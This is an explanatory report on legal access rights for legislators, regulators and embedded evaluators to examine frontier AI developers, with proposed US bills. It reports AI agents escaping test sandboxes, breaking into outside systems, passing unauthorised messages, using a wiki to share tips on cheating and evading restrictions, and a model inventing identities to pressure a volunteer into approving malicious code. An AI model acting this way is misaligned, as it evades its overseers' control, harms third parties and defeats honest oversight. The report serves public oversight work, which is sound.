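# Legal rights of access for legislators and inspectors to examine AI developers

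## Who wants to examine AI developers, and what there is to examine

An access right is a legal power to see an organisation's documents, systems, premises or people whether or not the organisation agrees. Governments have held such rights for decades over banks, drug factories, nuclear plants and prisons. They hold far fewer over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and those few are recent. Outsiders have mostly seen inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, through access by agreement, in which the company invites them, chooses the terms and can withdraw the invitation. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI systems under test at both companies got into other organisations' computers, and access by agreement became politically contested.

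### The overseers

People who call for "oversight" of AI companies rarely say whose, and the law gives each kind of overseer different tools.

Elected legislators have the most public standing but, individually, the least power. In the United States, a committee of Congress can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to hand over documents or testify, but an individual member cannot. The majority party runs the committees, so a minority member who wants information from a company can do little more than write to it. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised for after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and gain the subpoena power.

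The European Union's regulator for developers of general-purpose AI models is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act. The United States has no federal counterpart. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in late 2025, and both require companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies need not include the underlying test data and that neither law gives the state an independent way to check what it receives.

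Safety institutes are government laboratories that test models. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US Commerce Department has CAISI, which it renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Their staff have the expertise to understand what they would see inside a company, but they depend on the company to show it to them, and companies can limit what they show. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

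State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can investigate AI developers without an AI-specific law. They enforce statutes against deceiving consumers, which come with subpoena powers and apply to companies that sell chatbots to the public. Private auditors and evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, have no legal power of their own and see only what a contract allows.

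### What there is to examine

Anyone can query a public chatbot. Its developer also has unreleased models, which the company may already be using internally, and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive stages of training. They have the results of internal evaluations (the company's own tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), logs of what models did while working for the company, written safety procedures, and staff, who know which of the procedures people follow.

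With a copy of the model, an investigator can test what it is able to do, but they need logs to see what it did. Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, which may matter a good deal. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cheating, and unauthorised messages between AI systems, growing more frequent over a single training run. Only someone with access to the training records can check that account.

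The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August containing the most detailed public list of what an investigator might ask for. The list's eleven items include everything on an unreleased model that had taken part in a break-in, any notes that AI systems had left for later versions of themselves, and all internal complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing.

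Much of this material leaves no public trace. When a company releases a model, Kwon and Casper observe, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company says. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. It may also be riskier, since companies often run internal models without the usual refusals and give them access to code and servers that customers' chatbots can't reach. Most product regulation begins when the product reaches the market, so officials regulating internal models can't know what to ask for without information they could get only by asking. Kwon and Casper wrote this in January 2026, and by the end of July both OpenAI and Anthropic had described break-ins by models that fit the description. A law that took effect only at release would not have covered the unreleased model in OpenAI's case,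 which the company said was a research prototype it had never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026), or one of Anthropic's, an internal test model with no general release planned.

### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and using websites. Companies test agents in sandboxes, computers that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world. The table gives the dates of the three episodes that contributed most to the current debate about access.

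| What happened | When it began | When the company noticed | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | About 10 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organisations | April | 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
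| OpenAI agents turned a German programmers' wiki into a message board | May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |

According to OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face episode, an internal team saw agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the company's disclosure. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those messages meant, and testing resumed. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas who raised the matter in a letter, says OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let the evaluations continue both times. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had also described, on 20 July,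 a different model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

What OpenAI had published prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three break-ins and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and found no deliberate attempt to escape. It deserves credit for disclosing break-ins that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But for three months nobody knew about them, including Anthropic, and no outsider was in a position to find out.

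OpenAI did not come forward about the wiki. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, trading tips on how to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. Independent researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report.

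After the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed the episode. It classed the episode as misalignment, a failure of an AI system to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases already made public. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents, and promised a framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly supports this argument, since a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the categories of security breach or serious harm that trigger reports under the European code OpenAI has signed. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to use its new powers and stop relying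 on what companies report about themselves. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that American law required no disclosure. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported researchers' claim that the agents had reached at least twelve more websites.

### How outsiders gain access

Almost every kind of overseer tried to find out more that summer, and their attempts show what each means of access is worth.

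A request is the weakest form of access, because a company can refuse it without legal consequence, though it may be embarrassed. On 10 August House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI replied on 31 August. On 2 September Casar wrote back that the company had withheld the logs he had asked for and had mostly referred him to published reports. He had also asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. In a footnote, the company acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but gave no count or description. Reuters published its story on the wiki two days after Casar's letter. A full answer might well have revealed the wiki, but OpenAI faced no legal penalty for leaving it out.

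Calls for a hearing fared no better. Fifty-one House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for one, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), but Democrats were in the minority and needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing to hold one. A few days later, senators began sending letters too. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation in the Republican-controlled Senate. His letter could not compel an answer, but a company has more reason to answer someone whose party can issue a subpoena.

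Outside researchers can examine a developer by agreement, but either side can decline, and a company that ends the agreement early is liable for breach of contract at most. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on the premises in all and, according to METR (2026), took no payment. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or how the company had conducted its investigation. Such a limited review was unlikely to find a wiki that agents had been using since May. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with the companies to be let in again. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or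 review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A document demand is made under a statute, and a company that ignores it risks a fine. The AI Office can make such demands. In the United States, a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, though Kwon and Casper object that officials would first have to know which company to ask. In August, the fifteen attorneys general took the milder step of telling OpenAI to preserve its records, which did not require it to show them anything. They warned that a court could penalise the company for losing the records if a lawsuit followed.

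A subpoena obliges a company to hand over material, but the company can object and ask a judge to narrow the order or set it aside. If the company ignores the subpoena, the issuer has to go to court, where continued defiance can become contempt. These court proceedings take time. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states on 12 June, before any of the agent incidents had become public. Alabama added its own in August. The state wants all potentially relevant documents and data to decide whether OpenAI broke its law on deceptive trade practices, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Investigators who rely on subpoenas receive documents, usually well after the event,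 and have to trust the company's search for them.

An on-site inspection depends less on what a company chooses to disclose, because an inspector can find records that nobody mentioned. In most American industries, the owner can turn an inspector away until the inspector returns with an administrative warrant. This is a court's permission to check compliance with regulations, and judges grant it on a weaker justification than a criminal search requires. The consequences of refusing an inspector who has a warrant vary by industry.

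The strongest form of access is a permanent presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, with live access to monitoring data. An operator cannot realistically refuse them, because it accepts inspection as a condition of its licence to run the plant. American AI developers need no licence to train a model, so an official who wanted to be stationed at one would have no comparable leverage.

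### What is in dispute

People who agree that OpenAI disclosed too little still disagree about whether a right of entry would have helped. Some doubt that such a right works against a developer that refuses to comply, because guards can still turn away inspectors who are legally entitled to enter. The outcome then depends on the penalty and on how fast a judge acts.

People also disagree about whether developers' secrets can be protected during an examination. Thieves and rival governments would value a leading model's weights, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. They think safeguards from other industries, such as escorts, supervised document rooms and expiring accounts, can probably contain the risk. A developer might reasonably ask for examples of those safeguards protecting secrets as dangerous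 as these.

Another question is how deep access must go. Black-box access, which means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, exposes little, while white-box access, which lets a tester examine or alter the weights and internal computations, exposes far more. Neither would have been a dependable way to find the wiki. Somebody had to read the logs, because a tester can study a model closely and learn nothing about what copies of it did in May.

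It is also unclear what courts will allow. The US Constitution limits searches of business premises, and developers will probably also object on trade secret and free speech grounds. The American precedents on inspection without a warrant come from businesses such as mines, gun dealers and junkyards, and lawyers can argue either way about whether a company that trains AI models resembles any of them.

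## The case for access by agreement

If a company agrees to give access, nobody has to settle those constitutional questions. The White House prefers this approach. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that officials wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. One official told Curi that the leading companies were fully able to hold back their own models if they were as worried as they sounded.

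A more demanding version of the view accepts that outsiders should have deep access to the companies soon, but holds that a government right of entry is the wrong way to provide it. On this view, invited testers would learn more, and a right of entry would create dangers of its own. Companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the arguments are good.

### Why compulsion might do harm

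Methods for testing AI change faster than statutes do. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic, and conceded that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. A legislature that wrote those standards now would be guessing. Agreements have changed within months, without a vote in Congress. CAISI had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to testing too, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms, The Next Web reported.

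The subject of the tests has changed just as quickly. In February 2026 METR began studying whether AI agents working inside four companies might act against their developers' wishes. By August it was measuring how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. A law written for tests of finished products would not have suited either project.

People who can do this work are also scarce. The Next Web reports that CAISI has fewer than 200 staff to assess models from companies that employ tens of thousands of researchers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and it also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If one small nonprofit works with so many developers and government bodies, a government that compelled inspections everywhere would have to hire from the same few people or send officials who could not understand what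 they saw. Washington has not made recruitment easier. Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run CAISI, but the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his link to Anthropic.

The shortage of testers is a weaker argument for access by agreement than it seems, because it limits invited testing as much as compelled inspection. The same few people could do more if they had a legal right to choose which developers to examine.

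Copying model weights for outside examination creates a security risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, treats model weights and the systems used for training as targets for well-resourced states. A second copy on a government server would give thieves another target. Even evaluators that hold no weights attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill with it. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Under an agreement, the company can limit such risks by choosing where evaluators work. Anthropic gave METR's staff company equipment and a workspace in its own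 offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This is a good argument against giving governments custody of model weights, but a much weaker one against a right of entry, since an official could sit at a company machine just as METR's staff did.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights in one respect. Weights are enormous files, so a company can watch for their removal, but a useful fact about how it trained its model may fit in a sentence that an inspector will remember. Whatever protection the law gives such secrets, a developer will talk more freely to someone it trusts to keep them. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A developer that dislikes these precautions can decline to work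 with METR, but it could not refuse an inspector who had a legal right of access and was careless with secrets.

The argument about political abuse has the most recent evidence. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in effect blacklisting it, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. The National Security Agency used Mythos despite the blacklist, The Next Web reported. Parts of one government were therefore punishing a company, restricting its sales and using its product at the same time. If that government could also inspect the company whenever it liked, it could time inspections to do harm, leak what it found, or offer to leave in return for a concession unrelated to safety. In its June framework, Anthropic asks for safeguards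 against official misuse even of the powers it wants governments to have.

I would be wrong, however, to conclude that the absence of an inspection law protects anyone.

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic without an access statute. A statute can at least limit what inspectors ask for, require them to give reasons and let a judge review a demand. When a company submits to testing partly to avoid something worse, as The Next Web suggests the signatories did, no text limits the requests.

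### What agreements have produced

By the spring of 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, though the public knows little about the results. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards removed so that testers could see whether a model would help with biological weapons or automate a cyberattack. This is an advantage of cooperation, since a company that resented the request might supply the version its customers use and leave testers to get past the refusals.

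UK AISI's tests have revealed behaviour that a developer would rather not publish. During one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer on GitHub into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to Bot Mutiny's report on Anthropic's disclosure. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the episode shows that an outside test can itself affect people who are not part of it.

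The most ambitious offer came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough 2026) lists the practical terms: desks, access badges, and a right to publish the main findings, including what access the company had refused, without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI voiced support within hours.

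Embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic well before December. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun. EconoTimes put the team at six people. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's own assignment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

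The results appeared on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

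The most telling result of this access was a comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The public report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) showed that the private version was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Only someone with both documents could have noticed the difference in tone, and Anthropic let METR describe it.

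METR got its desk at Anthropic despite having criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic then invited METR back and showed it more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four held back anything important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

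OpenAI acted later, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

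Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the parties to that accord, which dates from 29 September. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models but is not a signatory. The six companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, without saying when. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

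### What a company can take back

The most obvious objection is that a company can withdraw. Developers can leave CAISI's voluntary agreements at any time, and the centre has no subpoena power. A company that found something alarming in a new model could legally decline to submit it and release it anyway. A developer can also withdraw only part of an assessment. Midway through METR's autumn assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That division is one of the better measures of whether a company means what it says about safety, but METR could only record that the check had not happened.

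Redaction is a less visible way of withdrawing access. Anthropic kept the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers did not see the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of forecasts. Amodei had promised that findings would be published without editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with these redactions unless "findings" means only the verdict.

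Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. This is the trade secrets argument again, and it is a fair one. METR could state its conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on redacted material. These were better terms than METR had for its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, where Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft (METR, 2026). A government inspector's public report would have gaps too, but the inspector's superiors would have the full version and could act on it. After METR's assessment, only METR's and Anthropic's staff had seen the evidence, and METR's staff had no power to act.

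METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticised them anyway. A system that relies on evaluators to take that risk every time is fragile, even if current evaluators are willing to take it.

### Who picks the auditor, and who leans on the tester

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the people it examines, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges compares METR with accountants, whose rules would treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited firm as a conflict of interest. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

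One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict of interest review that person's work. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

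Evaluators' financial ties to developers are easier to regulate than their personal ones. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Accenture, by contrast, earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they examine or depend on it, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. A common fund, or licensing auditors as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could keep an auditor's income from depending on the goodwill of the company it audits, without giving anyone a right of entry. Friendships and marriages are harder to regulate in a field this small, and a public inspectorate would recruit from the same circle.

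Governments can distort voluntary testing too. Washington has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. A British institute that relies on an American company's consent has no legal means of countering such a request. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Supporters of agreement can fairly reply that this supports their point about political abuse, and that giving the same officials a legal right of entry would make the abuse worse, but it also shows that a company's consent does not keep politics out of the testing.

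### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a separate difficulty in its title. Companies have promised outsiders access, but that promise does not make the results useful. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point to TechCrunch, saying that evaluators' expertise and reproducible tests matter alongside access.

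METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this. Few outsiders have seen as much of a developer's internal data, yet METR's central measurement still varied considerably with the method. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores and found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

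Neither more access nor a warrant would have fixed that. A company's consent can help, because its researchers can explain what a number means and warn visitors about misleading ones. But consent may not be enough to confirm that a company has done what it says. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the patches.

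### The companies that do not volunteer

Agreements cover only companies that are willing to sign them, and companies are more willing when they fear legislation. Ough suggested that Amodei's proposal might last longer than earlier safety initiatives because it could help companies avoid legislation. The Next Web inferred that voluntary testing has leverage only while Washington can credibly threaten to legislate, and the administration has said that it prefers light-touch regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race.

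Amodei does not defend agreement as a permanent arrangement. Even in September he wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's offer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further and listed embedded evaluators among five elements he thinks any effective AI safety law should contain. He also reported that these evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, where he could admit them without anyone's permission.

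## The case for a regulator with a legal right to enter

Amodei could also send those evaluators home without anyone's permission. The main argument for a legal right of access is that, if access depends on consent, companies are most likely to refuse it when there is most to see. A company that has just found something alarming in its newest model most needs examining, but it has much more to lose by letting outsiders look than a company whose models behave well.

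A company seldom needs to expel its evaluators to limit what outsiders learn, even if, as defenders of agreements might argue, an expulsion would alert the public that something was wrong. Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power but let the rest of METR's assessment continue. OpenAI dealt with Casar's question about unauthorised internet access in a footnote. Both companies may have had innocent reasons, but METR and Casar had no way to find out.

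The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others. The signatories complained that AI companies decide how far their own voluntary commitments extend. They asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government set the safety standards.

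Voluntary access also penalises candour. Anthropic searched its own test runs, found the three break-ins and took the bad publicity. A competitor that never searched its own logs had nothing to disclose. If the same inspector could read every company's logs, a company would no longer look worse for having searched its own more thoroughly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them at every company.

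Officials could also do more with what they saw. A regulator could order a company to change something, if Congress had given it that power, whereas METR's staff had no power to act on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Some tests need government resources. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. An official who has seen the secret material on a weapon can judge how close a model's answer comes to it, which most private testers can't do.

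Even without an access law, officials have put pressure on developers in cases besides the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In an August blueprint for legislation, ARI (2026) described the Trump administration as regularly holding back new frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A developer can't comply with a criterion it has never seen, or ask a judge whether an official applied it properly.

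### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most in who would carry out the examinations. The table includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act because its sponsor has since changed the bill significantly.

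| Proposal | Who would examine developers | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Temporary emergency orders | Federal law overrides them on transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Survive |
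| MONITOR Act, December 2026 (Schiff, Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency orders | Survive |

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the government licenses to check AI developers. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details what such a verifier could demand. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, must hire a verifier. On request, they must give it unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and whatever else the assessment reasonably requires. This goes well beyond testing a finished model.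 For example, a verifier could ask for the logs that METR saw for one week in July, and for those from May.

The bill covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, but does not define "internal use". A developer might therefore argue that a prototype still under test, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, is not yet in use. The verifier would have a good reply, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers the development and storage of a model. Still, it would be better to settle the point in the bill than to leave it to a judge.

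The access clause does not mention model weights, although the bill defines them elsewhere. A verifier could argue that they are part of the company's "systems". The developer would probably answer that anyone can test a model on the company's machines without holding a copy, and that answer may well be enough for most purposes.

The July text protects secrets by letting the company set security rules for its visitors. The rules for a verifier must be narrowly tailored to trade secrets and confidential business information. The rules can be stricter for a separate annual audit, which also applies to somewhat smaller developers. In that audit, the company may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. A verifier must submit a report at least every six months and describe in it any significant limits the company placed on its access. The regulator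 receives the report at the same time as the company, so the company cannot edit it first. METR had no such protection when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1.

The bill's redaction clauses need work because they differ on what the regulator can see. One requires a developer to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the regulator under this bill, an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Another gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the annual audit report in redacted form. A developer's lawyers could use this difference to argue for withholding the full report. If the regulator can see no more than the public, the audit has the same weakness as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

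Refusal would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a year of defiance on a single count would cost at most $365 million. A company in the top tier has by definition spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and might think the fine worth paying to protect a lead. The penalties are ten times higher for defying an emergency order, and wilful defiance is a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

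Such an order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The July bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. To a developer whose releases have been held back for unstated reasons, that clause may matter more than the secrecy provisions.

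The July bill lets the verifier inside AI developers but gives the regulator itself no right of entry. Federal officials receive reports, refer suspected violations to lawyers and, in an emergency, issue orders. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart", with a big stick attached, which seems fair.

Trahan's revised version keeps the verifiers but no longer overrides stronger state laws. The change addresses one of the main criticisms of the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which FRONTIER came. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), a legal research group, opposed passing that draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The change has also left the new bill without the formal backing of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan,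 though Trahan says they are still talking.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in what his office called a major AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. Its strength is that a developer that needs approval to release a model can't keep the verifier out and still sell the product. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice. But any approval rule tied to release gives the verifier little power over a model the developer never means to sell, and some of the models that caused trouble in 2026 were like this.

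The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the right that the letter-writers and Schiff's September essay seemed to be asking for. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. CAISI could also require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Officials would have to watch development as it happened to check compliance with such limits, because they couldn't do so by testing a finished model. That is a strong reason to place them inside the companies.

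Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and targeted emergency powers in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could have sued OpenAI under such a rule, and the lawsuit would have given Hugging Face's lawyers access to OpenAI's records.

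Some legislators would settle for narrower access. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on how much of its development work AI is doing, including estimates of work that no human reviewed. Anthropic showed METR similar figures and then partly redacted them. The power to request these figures is useful only if the company has to answer.

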